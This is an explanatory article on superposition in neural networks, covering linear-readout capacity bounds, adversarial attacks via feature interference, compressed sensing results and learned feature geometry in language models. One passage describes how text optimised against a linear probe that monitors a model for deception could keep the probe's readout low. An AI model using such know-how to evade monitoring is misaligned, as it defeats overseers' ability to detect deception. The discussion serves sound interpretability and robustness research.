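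For 100 active features out of a million, k·ln(m/k) is about 920, while k²·ln m is about 138,000. Both figures leave out constants. Any combination of a few directions must have nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular, which is a stronger condition than small pairwise overlaps. Random directions meet this condition with high probability.

Like a single neuron, the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder cannot carry out such a search, because it takes only one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that the encoder is thus subject to the limits of linear readout, whereas a transformer, the architecture of current language models, can in principle refine its estimates over several steps. The k² bound therefore applies to what the next layer can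 read in one step, and a network might get around it by using several layers.

### Inputs chosen to cause interference

The best reason to care about the worst case is that an attacker may search for it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the network's error, which can lead them to combinations of features that no ordinary input would contain.

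Suppose the layer with a million features uses random directions. An attacker who can activate any 100 features would choose the 100 that overlap most with the target feature. Their overlaps average about 0.062, so the target would have a readout of about 6.2 even when absent, about six times that of a fully present feature. Activating 100 features at random would typically shift the readout by only about 0.16.

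An attack can also consist of many tiny changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes an attack that changes each interfering feature by a small amount δⱼ. Each change shifts the target by only δⱼ times the overlap, but the shifts can all have the same sign. A bias that suppresses ordinary interference will not stop a large enough sum. For a change of fixed total length, the best attack shifts the readout by √(m/d) times that length, or 15.6 times for this layer. If the attacker could adjust every feature separately, changing each by about 0.00003 would move a readout by 1/2.

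This calculation implies that the squared error an attacker can cause grows with m/d, the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues had observed a similar relationship in their toy models, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve superposition.

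Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks. They trained 30 models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often features were active. Each attack could change the input by up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the models stored features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

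Predicting the attack itself gives more direct evidence. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to sort inputs into more classes than their middle layer had dimensions. Here each class is a feature, so its direction can be read from the weights. The theoretically best attack changes each input according to how its direction overlaps with the difference between the target class and the true class. Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions.

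Attacks also transferred between models whose features were arranged similarly. When correlations in the data forced separately trained models into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on ten classes of images and narrowed the layer before the output. The correlation between the interference between classes and the attack's effect on classes that were neither its source nor its target was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues note that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat across these widths, so the attacks on the wider models must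 have relied mostly on something other than interference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their evidence also concerns output classes, not the far more numerous features of a middle layer.

### Whether training against attacks reduces superposition

If interference causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in their toy models when they trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. They describe ordinary training as reducing average interference and adversarial training as reducing the maximum. Their description is an intuition rather than a derivation, but it matches the difference between a typical-case and a worst-case standard.

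Gorton and Lewis then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that had become simpler for another reason would also be easier to reconstruct. In the last group of layers, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real model, so they could not measure how much of the model's vulnerability comes from superposition.

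Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in the same kind of toy model, with 20 dimensions and 100 features. Elimadi set the probability that a feature was inactive to 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 or 0.90. At all four levels, adversarial training made the model drop more features than ordinary training did. Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at every level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

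The result is clear, but the experiment's design makes it hard to attribute to interference. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input length, nearly all of which comes from the strong features. The budget was therefore roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, so an attack could overwhelm a weak feature even if that feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others. Weak features also matter about 900 times less to the squared error, so the model loses little by dropping them. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features, and notes that the results can be sensitive to the ratio between strong and weak values. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, but it doesn't show that interference made those features fragile.

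Real networks may not follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder. As models became more robust, this estimate sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on how hard the task was relative to the network's capacity. Both this estimate and the reconstruction error that Gorton and Lewis use are indirect measures, so neither settles whether robust networks store fewer features.

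### The objection that ordinary inputs are not adversarial

Even the research on attacks supports the obvious objection to the guarantee view. Stevinson and colleagues say that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, and that attackers succeed by activating features in combinations that natural data never produces. Garg and colleagues' proof relies on such a combination. It takes k features that all push one readout in the same direction and activates them together at full strength, whether or not any text could activate them that way.

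The objection is right about what the bound implies for ordinary text. Finding 100 active features in a 4,096-dimensional layer would be consistent with the ceiling of 65, because linear readout with a threshold would still fail on some combinations of 100 features, but those combinations might never occur. A guarantee that covers only the combinations text can produce might need far fewer dimensions. The k² bound is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a trained model uses.

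The objection is much weaker when someone optimises the input. Suppose a developer uses a linear probe to monitor a model for signs of deception. Anyone who searches for text that keeps the probe's readout low is looking for interference that lowers it, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary text may still fail on the text this search finds. An attacker can choose the text but can't set the features directly, so the worst combination of features may be impossible to produce. But unless it is known which combinations text can produce, only a guarantee that covers every combination can rule out this kind of failure.

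Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover every attack. Because the readout is linear, a guarantee for k features at full strength also covers any number of weaker ones whose strengths add up to at most k. The attack that changes a million features by 0.00003 each has a total strength of about 26, well above the limit of four that can be guaranteed with random directions. The guarantee also covers only the reading of features that are already in the layer, so it doesn't prevent an attack from making earlier layers compute the wrong features.

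A weaker guarantee requires far fewer dimensions. Vompa proves that for any one fixed set of k active features, random directions allow accurate linear readout with high probability using on the order of k·log m dimensions. The probability is over the random choice of directions, which are drawn after the set of features is fixed, so the result does not cover an attacker who sees the directions first and then chooses the features.

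## The view that typical inputs set the limit

On most inputs, the interference from different features has different signs and largely cancels. An estimate for typical inputs therefore allows more active features than a guarantee for every input. How many more depends on what counts as a correct reading. A 2024 blog post on the drawbacks of superposition and its comments show how easily people confuse the possible answers.

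The post asks how many features can be active before noise drowns out the signal. It takes the typical overlap between two of the m features from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma:

ε = √(8 ln m/d)

It then lets the contributions of k active features add up like the steps of a random walk, for a total noise of about ε√k. A present feature has a readout of 1, so the noise stays below the signal as long as

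k < d/(8 ln m)

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of 0.164 and at most 37 active features.

One commenter objected that two random unit vectors typically overlap by 1/√d, with no logarithm. The condition then becomes k < d, which allows 4,096 active features, about 110 times as many. Another commenter tried the original formula on 100 features in 100 dimensions. It allows only 2.7 active features, although all 100 can be active without interference because each can have its own perpendicular direction.

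The author accepted both points and explained that they had assumed the typical overlap would be about as large as the largest one. But someone else suggested that the logarithm might belong in the estimate anyway, because large interference somewhere becomes harder to avoid as the number of features grows. No one in the thread settled which quantity matters. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a 2025 follow-up which the same author co-wrote, still uses the formula to estimate how many features a layer can store.

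### How interference adds up

The commenter's figure matches the typical overlap found earlier for coin-flip vectors, and symmetry extends it to random directions in general. If we take the first direction as an axis, the overlap is one of the second direction's d coordinates. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The overlap itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, or 1/64 here.

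*How much superposition is there*, a 2026 blog post, gives the distribution of the squared overlap as a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. In thousands of dimensions, the overlap is very close to normally distributed. About two-thirds of pairs overlap by less than 1/64, and 95% by less than 1/32. An overlap of 0.164 is far from typical, at 10.5 standard deviations from zero. The chance that a random set of a million directions contains even one pair with an overlap that large is below one in ten trillion.

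The standard deviation depends only on d, while the largest overlap also rises, very slowly, with the number of features. For a random set of directions, *How much superposition is there* calculates the average of each direction's largest overlap with any other. This average is lower for 10 trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions than for 100,000 directions in 768.

To get from single overlaps to interference, suppose that k other features are active at strength 1 and that their overlaps with the target feature are independent. The variances then add up, because the products of different overlaps average to zero. The total has variance k/d and standard deviation

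√(k/d)

With 100 active features this is 10/64, or about 0.16. If all 100 overlaps had their typical size and the same sign, the total would be ten times as large.

Rearranging a million directions hardly reduces this noise, because random directions already come close to the smallest possible root-mean-square overlap. That minimum is zero when there are only as many features as dimensions, because the directions can all be perpendicular. This is why 100 features in 100 dimensions can avoid the interference that random directions would cause.

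Noise also limits how precisely a layer can represent a feature's strength. The 2024 post estimates the number of distinguishable strengths per neuron as the signal divided by the noise. With the correct typical overlap, this ratio is √(d/k), or about six levels when 100 features are active. Features in superposition therefore tend to behave more like yes-or-no properties than finely graded quantities, as the post concludes.

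### Three answers for one layer

How many of the million features can be active at once depends on how strict the requirement is.

*The average noise must stay below the signal.* This requires √(k/d) < 1, so k can be anything below 4,096. The requirement is very weak, because at k = 4,096 the noise is typically as large as the signal, and a neuron with its threshold at 1/2 would misclassify 31% of the absent features as present.

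*No absent feature may cross the threshold on a typical input.* Nearly a million features are absent, and the interference on each behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(k/d). The largest of n such draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, a standard result that *Circuits in Superposition 2* also uses. Keeping the largest below the threshold requires

√(2 ln m) · √(k/d) < 1/2

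Squaring both sides and solving for k gives k < d/(8 ln m), which is 37.

If the requirement is that no absent feature crosses the threshold on any input, then with random directions the guarantee derived earlier from the largest overlap covers k up to √(d/(16 ln m)), which is about 4.

The limit of 37 matches the formula in the 2024 post, although the derivation is different. The 8 appears in both by coincidence. In the post it is a constant from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and here it is the 2 from the normal distribution times the 4 from squaring 1/2. The logarithm appears in both because each calculation bounds the largest of many random quantities, which are distances between pairs of points in the lemma and readouts on a single input here. The commenter was right about the noise on one average feature. The post's formula is right for reading a million features at once, although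 the post derived it from a wrong value for the typical overlap.

The table covers cases between these limits, with random directions and a threshold of 1/2. A false reading occurs when an absent feature's readout exceeds the threshold.

| Active features | Typical interference | Expected false readings per input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 20 | 0.07 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
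| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 32,000 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 310,000 |

The row for 100 active features is the most relevant, since sparse autoencoders typically find between 50 and 300 on a token. Each readout in that row is correct 99.93% of the time, but false readings still outnumber the features present by seven to one. Treating every feature as absent would produce fewer errors, only 100.

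A higher threshold removes most of these errors. Absent features are about 10,000 times as common as present ones, so it is worth missing a few present features to avoid many false readings. A threshold of about 0.72, which a network can set with its biases, gives the fewest total errors, with roughly two false readings and four missed features. If a layer instead passes on its raw readouts, the noise adds a squared error of k/d to each feature, whereas dropping a feature adds only k/m on average. Storing all million features would then produce 244 times as much squared error as storing none. This fits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which networks without a ReLU never used superposition.

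The next layer also doesn't read a million features one by one. The logarithm in d/(8 ln m) comes from the number of readouts, not the number of stored features. If 4,096 neurons each read one feature, the limit rises from 37 to 62 active features. With 100 active, about three of the neurons would give a false reading at a threshold of 1/2. Whether three false readings matter depends on what the network does with them. A commenter on the 2024 post similarly argued that the drawbacks of noisy storage should be compared with those of storing the feature another way or not at all.

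Solving the formula for m gives exp(d/(8k)), which is the form *Circuits in Superposition 2* uses for single features. This number is very sensitive to k, since halving k squares it. The formula gives 130 billion features if 20 may be active at once, a million if 37 may be, 28,000 if 50 may be, and 167 if 100 may be. The last figure is far too low, as is the 2.7 in the comments, because 4,096 features could be given perpendicular directions, and any number of them could then be active without interference.

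### How rare the bad inputs are

When the number of active features, k, is at most 37, the expected number of false readings per input is close to the share of inputs that produce any. That share is about 7% at k = 37, one in 400 at k = 30, one in 2.4 million at k = 20, and about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ at k = 10. *How much superposition is there* takes 10 trillion tokens as the length of a typical training run. With twelve active features per token, a layer with random directions would probably produce no false readings in a run of that length.

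A guarantee for every input has to cover far more cases than any training run. There are about 1.4 × 10³³ ways to choose six active features from a million, and each leaves nearly a million absent features that could cross the threshold. If the directions are random, the probability that a given absent feature does so is about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, so we should expect roughly three or four failures across all combinations of six. With five active features, the expected number is less than one trillionth, so the directions would almost certainly be readable for every combination. The guarantee of four is therefore only slightly pessimistic about the worst case, but the worst case gives almost no information about typical inputs.

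The same kind of counting shows why the number of dimensions has to grow with k² when every input matters. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates the largest error in a network that computes with features in superposition by treating every possible input as another draw from a normal distribution. For storage, there are roughly mᵏ inputs instead of one, so the largest interference is about √(2k ln m) standard deviations instead of √(2 ln m). The condition becomes

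√(2k ln m) · √(k/d) < 1/2

and hence k² < d/(8 ln m). The limit for every input is therefore about the square root of the limit for a typical input: √37 is 6.1, in line with the first failures at six. The draws are not really independent, because all inputs share the same directions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* acknowledges this for its own case and argues that the effect is small when few of the many circuits are active. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not rely on such an assumption, and it shows that no arrangement can avoid growth at close to this rate.

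When 37 features are active, the worst input is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. For any given absent feature, only one of about 10¹⁷⁹ possible combinations consists of the 37 features that overlap with it most. That combination would push the absent feature's readout to about 2.4, whereas a typical combination shifts it by 0.1.

Choosing the directions carefully can narrow the gap. The polynomial vectors described earlier allow any 21 features to be active, more than half of the 37 that random directions allow on a typical input. The large difference between 4 and 37 therefore comes partly from using random directions, although the two limits do grow at different rates as layers get wider.

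### The same split in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing ran into this gap well before anyone applied it to language models, and researchers there call it the square-root bottleneck. Tropp, in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* (2007), started from the known bound for every input. Call the largest overlap in the set its coherence, μ. Any k directions are linearly independent if

(k − 1)μ < 1

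Independence means that the strengths of the active features can be calculated once the set of active features is known. The Welch bound prevents μ from being much below 1/√d for this layer, so the guarantee holds only up to about √d, or 64, features.

Tropp then considered a random set of k directions instead of every set. When the coherence is close to its minimum and the directions are evenly spread, most sets are nearly perpendicular for k up to a constant times d/ln d. This limit grows much faster with d than the bound for every set, but the constant is small. If μ is 1/64, the explicit estimate in the proof covers about 13 active features in 4,096 dimensions, while the bound for every set covers 64. The estimate for random sets would exceed that bound only at nearly 800,000 dimensions. Tropp notes that the new result improves on the old one only when d is quite large.

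Finding out which features are active is a harder problem. For basis pursuit, the decoder that searches for the strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values, Tropp proved that the probability of failure is at most

2m · exp(−1/(8μ²k))

provided that the active directions are well separated and the signs of the strengths are random. (The theorem is for complex numbers, where a random phase takes the place of a random sign.) Setting μ to 1/√d turns the exponent into −d/(8k), so the bound becomes useful when k falls to about d/(8 ln m), the same limit as before. For at most a 1% chance of failure in this layer, it allows 26 active features.

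A network cannot run basis pursuit in one step. *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, by Schnass and Vandergheynst, studies a method closer to the network's situation, which takes the inner product of the signal with every direction and keeps the k largest. The paper's motivating problem, which matches the running example, is to recover the 100 most important components of a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. The picture has 4,096 dimensions, and the worst-case theory covers at most 64 components.

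In their model, both the choice of active features and the sizes of their strengths can be arbitrary, and only the signs are random. They place a threshold at half the smallest strength, as in the calculation above, and bound the probability of failure by

2m · exp(−c · (x_min/x_max)²/(8μ₂²))

Here x_min and x_max are the smallest and largest strengths, and μ₂² is the largest possible sum of the squared overlaps between one direction and k others. If all overlaps have a similar size, μ₂² is about k/d, which gives the formula d/(8 ln m) again. The constant c is 1 for random phases but 1/16 for random signs, so the proven limit is much lower for real numbers.

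The method does better than this in simulations. Schnass and Vandergheynst combined two sets of perpendicular directions in 256 to 4,096 dimensions and tested 1,000 random signals for each setting. The success rates followed a limit of about 0.3 · d/ln(2d), which is 136 active features for 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 57 if 1/8 replaces 0.3. Much of the difference probably comes from how the directions are arranged. Each direction is exactly perpendicular to the others in its own set, so only about half of the active features interfere with it, which doubles the limit from 57 to 114.

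*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives the sharpest comparison between most inputs and all inputs. It describes basis pursuit geometrically. The vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a many-dimensional version of the octahedron, and each choice of active features and signs corresponds to one of its faces. Storing the features in fewer dimensions flattens this shape. Basis pursuit recovers a combination if its face is still on the surface after the flattening and fails if the face is now in the interior.

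Counting the surviving faces gives thresholds for random directions when m is much larger than d. Nearly all combinations are recoverable if k is below

d/(2 ln(m/d))

and all of them are recoverable if k is below

d/(2e · ln(m/(d√π)))

where e is 2.718. For the million-feature layer, these limits are about 370 and 150. The formula for most inputs is already accurate at ratios of d to m between 0.001 and 0.01, which includes this layer, but the formula for all inputs overstates the true threshold somewhat. Above the threshold for most inputs, a substantial share of combinations fails, so 370 is a real limit for random directions and not just a gap in the proof.

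Donoho and Tanner stress that their guarantee for every input holds even if a malicious opponent who knows all the directions chooses the active features and their strengths. This guarantee lowers the limit only by a factor of about e, whereas demanding the same of a single linear step lowers the limit from 37 to its square root, about 6. The difference between the worst case and the typical case therefore matters much less for a decoder that can search than for a neuron that reads a feature with one inner product.

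### What the averages depend on

All of these typical-case results assume some randomness that makes the interference cancel. In most compressed-sensing results, the directions are fixed and the strengths have random signs. A feature in a language model is usually either absent or present with a positive strength, so the cancellation has to come from the directions instead, which must have positive and negative overlaps in about equal measure.

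Assuming random signs greatly reduces the estimated shift in a feature's readout. In the attack described earlier, the 100 features with the largest overlaps push an absent feature's readout to about 6.2. If an attacker chose those same features but their signs were random, the typical shift would be about 0.62.

A small nonzero average in the overlaps can undo the cancellation. If a feature's overlaps with the active features average 0.005 instead of zero, 100 active features will shift the readout by 0.5, which is enough to reach the threshold, even though 0.005 is only a third of the typical size of a single overlap. The shift grows with the number of active features, k, rather than with √k. A neuron's bias can subtract the shift if it is the same on every input, but not if it depends on the topic of the text. *Circuits in Superposition 2* similarly warns that errors from circuits that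 do similar things can add up systematically.

A few large overlaps do less harm on average than a small bias, though they can still do some. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) shows that most sets of k directions are nearly perpendicular if the mean-square overlap is below about 1/k and the largest overlap is below about 1/k^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 active features, this would allow a largest overlap of around 0.3, whereas the simple guarantee for every input allows only about 0.005.

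But this condition only concerns active features. Suppose, in an example adapted from Tropp, that each of the million features had a twin with exactly the same direction. A random set of 100 active features would contain twins on only about one input in 200, so the active directions would nearly always be well separated. Yet on almost every input, each active feature would make its absent twin look fully present. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) points out that well-separated active sets are not enough for recovery, and adds a separate condition on how strongly each absent feature's direction overlaps with the active set as a whole.

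Unequal strengths lower the limit for weak features. Interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much noise as 100 features of strength 1. If a neuron must detect a feature of strength 1/2 among others of strength 1, its threshold must drop to 1/4, and the limit for a typical input falls from 37 active features to 9. The bound of Schnass and Vandergheynst includes the same reduction as the factor (x_min/x_max)². Basis pursuit avoids it, since Tropp's result allows strengths of any size.

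The assumption that features are active independently of one another is the least realistic, because the features of a text come in related groups. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) relaxes this assumption in part. It considers a set of directions that contains a large group with much smaller overlaps than the rest. Any combination of features from that group may be active, and only the remaining active features need to be chosen at random. Under some further technical conditions, the limit is still on the order of d/ln m. For the million-feature layer, leaving out constants, the group would need about 300 features whose overlaps with one another are at most 0.0034, about a fifth of the typical overlap between random directions. Features that often occur together would then do little harm, as long as the network gives them directions this close to perpendicular.

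## The view that learned structure matters more than either regime

The calculations so far place feature directions at random or arrange them to keep the largest overlap small. Some researchers argue that training does neither. If a network positions features according to how often they occur together in text, related ones such as tennis and Wimbledon may overlap far more than random directions would. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives some sign of this, reporting more cross-talk in each of the 40 sets of learned directions it examined than in random directions.

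Large overlaps can make a network more accurate on common combinations of features and less accurate on rare ones, so they are not necessarily a defect.

### How overlap can reduce error

Suppose a network has a single dimension for two features, "December" and "Christmas". Each is either 0 or 1 and is present in 10% of texts. The network could store them in two ways:

- *Opposite directions.* This is the arrangement described earlier, with the features at +1 and −1 on a line and a ReLU for each readout. The squared error is 2 if both are present and 0 otherwise.
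- *The same direction.* Each feature adds 1/√2 to the activation, and each readout multiplies the activation by 1/√2. Both readouts equal half the number of features present. They are correct when both features or neither is present. When only one is present, both readouts are 1/2 and the squared error is 1/2.

If b is the probability that both features are present, the expected error is 2b for opposite directions and 0.1 − b for the same direction. The better choice depends on how often the features occur together:

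| | Both present | Error, opposite directions | Error, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 1% of texts | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Strongly related features | 8% of texts | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Sharing a direction gives the lower error once each feature is present more than a third of the time when the other is. When both are present, half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half from interference. The interference is constructive because it supplies the part of the signal that the shortened direction lacks.

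A text that mentions Christmas but not December produces the same activation as one that mentions December but not Christmas, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two texts apart. The average error is still low because such texts are rare.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, extend this reasoning to many features. Suppose the strengths of m features vary in at most d independent ways. A network with d dimensions can then reconstruct all of them without a ReLU, however large m is. Once the average strengths have been subtracted, the interference on feature i is exactly

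(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) · zᵢ

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, which may now be shorter than 1. Interference is therefore proportional to the feature itself. As Shi and colleagues point out, the error of a linear readout depends on how the features vary together as well as on how much their directions overlap. The earlier estimate that storing a million features with raw readouts causes 244 times as much squared error as storing none assumed that the features were independent.

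Some harmful interference remains because real features do not fit perfectly into d dimensions. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of this interference, so a network can use both methods at once.

Training can also favour constructive interference because it needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length close to 1, so for m features the squared weights add up to about m. If the features are instead projected onto d shared dimensions, the squared weights add up to only d, which is 244 times smaller for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore pushes networks towards shared directions, as does having far fewer dimensions than features.

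### Features from real text

To test this, Prieto and colleagues needed features that had realistic correlations and whose true values they knew, so they used words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues had used for independent features.

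With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This matches the argument about small weights.

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The same circle appears in the data before training, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they usually appear. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the month features, even though no two months' directions were perpendicular.

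A simpler experiment with twelve artificial months shows how the arrangement depends on the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the months in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which requires a ReLU. With twelve, it gave each month its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

Constructive interference is easiest to see in words that the network reconstructs poorly on their own. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost nothing of it. In real text, the network explained more than half of the variance in that word, and interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias usually suppressed the false signal. Interference improved the reconstruction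 of the weather abbreviation "mbar" in every passage that contained it, but the network could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context.

Even more unexpectedly, a linear readout recovered more of the network's output when the blocks of text were larger. Larger blocks contain more words, so more features are active at once, and in both the worst-case and typical-case calculations this can only make reading harder. But the words in larger blocks also varied in fewer independent ways. The number of active features is therefore a poor guide to interference when those features are related.

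In a network with 800 dimensions, linear readouts explained at least half of the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear (ReLU) readout, and about 5,400 did not reach it with either. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance clustered by meaning, because the network had placed them near related words but stored little about each one. Finding a feature in a sensible position is therefore not evidence that the network can read it accurately.

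Circles can also form without words that occur together. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the answer wraps around as on a clock. No pair of numbers was more common than another, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles because it needed sines and cosines for its calculation. Another network, which judged the relative positions of American cities, learned their coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions in the city vectors, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

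The word experiments are clearly limited because the autoencoder only has to reproduce a list of words, while a language model has to predict the next token. A small transformer that predicted which words had already appeared also developed clusters and a circle of months, but that task is close to reconstruction.

### Overlaps that match human associations

Large language models show a similar pattern. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared the geometry of two Llama models with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The survey covered 360 words, rated on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale.

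Kozlowski and Boutyline built a matching set of directions from the models' middle layers. They averaged each word's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word, to get its vector. For each of 32 scales, they took ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences to get an axis. Words' positions along these axes correlated with human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

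The angles between the axes matter more for capacity. If people rated beautiful things as soft, the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes tended to point in similar directions. Three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes were perpendicular, three dimensions would capture 9%.

The smaller model has 3,072 dimensions, far more than it needs to make 32 axes perpendicular. Random axes would typically overlap by only about 0.018. Kozlowski and Boutyline argue that models use overlap to share information between important features rather than making them perpendicular. They trace the idea to a 1986 account of distributed representations by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in which overlap lets a network apply what it has learned about one thing to similar things.

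The overlaps also affected the models' output. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one axis to the activations for a word and asked the model to rate the word on a different scale. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect grew with the overlap between the two axes. It was much smaller in the larger model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

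### Overlap within a single question

Sharing information helps when related features should rise and fall together, but some tasks require a model to keep them apart. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap predicts failures on such tasks.

Their argument starts from the fact that exact recovery in compressed sensing assumes activations without noise. With noise, standard guarantees depend on the coherence, the largest overlap in the whole set. Lu and colleagues consider this the wrong quantity for predicting a particular error, because a badly overlapping pair does no harm to a question that involves neither feature. They propose the local cumulative coherence instead. For the set S of features relevant to an input, it is

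α(S) = maxᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where i and j are both in S. In words, one adds up each relevant feature's overlaps with the other relevant features and takes the largest total.

Suppose a question involves four features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If the directions are random, the absolute overlaps between any one of these features and the other three typically add up to about 0.04. If the four are related and each pair overlaps by 0.3, the sum is 0.9. Changing these six overlaps would hardly affect the average over the layer's 500 billion pairs of features. Coherence, the largest absolute overlap between any two features, would be at least 0.3, but it would be just as high if the four features never appeared in the same question.

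Lu and colleagues also consider linear readouts. Suitable probes can compensate for overlap, but a network may not have learned the best ones. If each probe differs from its ideal by at most η, the additional error is at most η times the length of the activation vector, and overlapping features add up to a longer vector. The effect is modest for two features of length 1, whose sum has length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are identical, so overlap raises the limit on the additional error by at most 41%. The theory gives a reason to expect more errors without predicting how many.

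In practice, nobody has a list of a model's true features. Lu and colleagues therefore estimate a vector for each concept from activations on simple inputs, then calculate a version of α(S), called compositional interference, that averages the overlaps instead of adding them. Calculating it requires examples of the separate concepts but not the combined question. They then rank combinations by this score and check whether the model's failures are concentrated among the highest-scoring ones.

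They summarise each ranking by its PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of questions that the model gets wrong. The tests covered three kinds of task:

- *Synthetic commands.* SCAN is a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands.
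- *Multihop questions.* These combine two facts, as in the birth year of the author of *1984*. The test included only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately.
- *Multilingual recall.* The model had to state a fact in one of ten languages other than English. The score measured the overlap between the fact's vector, taken from an English prompt, and a set of directions typical of the other language.

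The table shows a selection of the results. The last two rows are for Llama-3.2-3B, the main model in the study.

| Test | Accuracy | Score of a random ranking | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 70% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 64 dimensions, 8% of commands | 96% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Multihop, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Multihop, OLMo-7B | 21% | 0.786 | 0.836 |
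| Multihop, Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Recall in Dutch | 78% | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Recall in Korean | 29% | 0.710 | 0.769 |

The score beat a random ranking in all ten languages on Llama-3.2-3B. On two other models, it beat random in 19 of 20 model-language pairs, 18 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was better than random for Japanese on Llama-2-7B, but not significantly, and slightly worse than random for Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese training data, may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a language.

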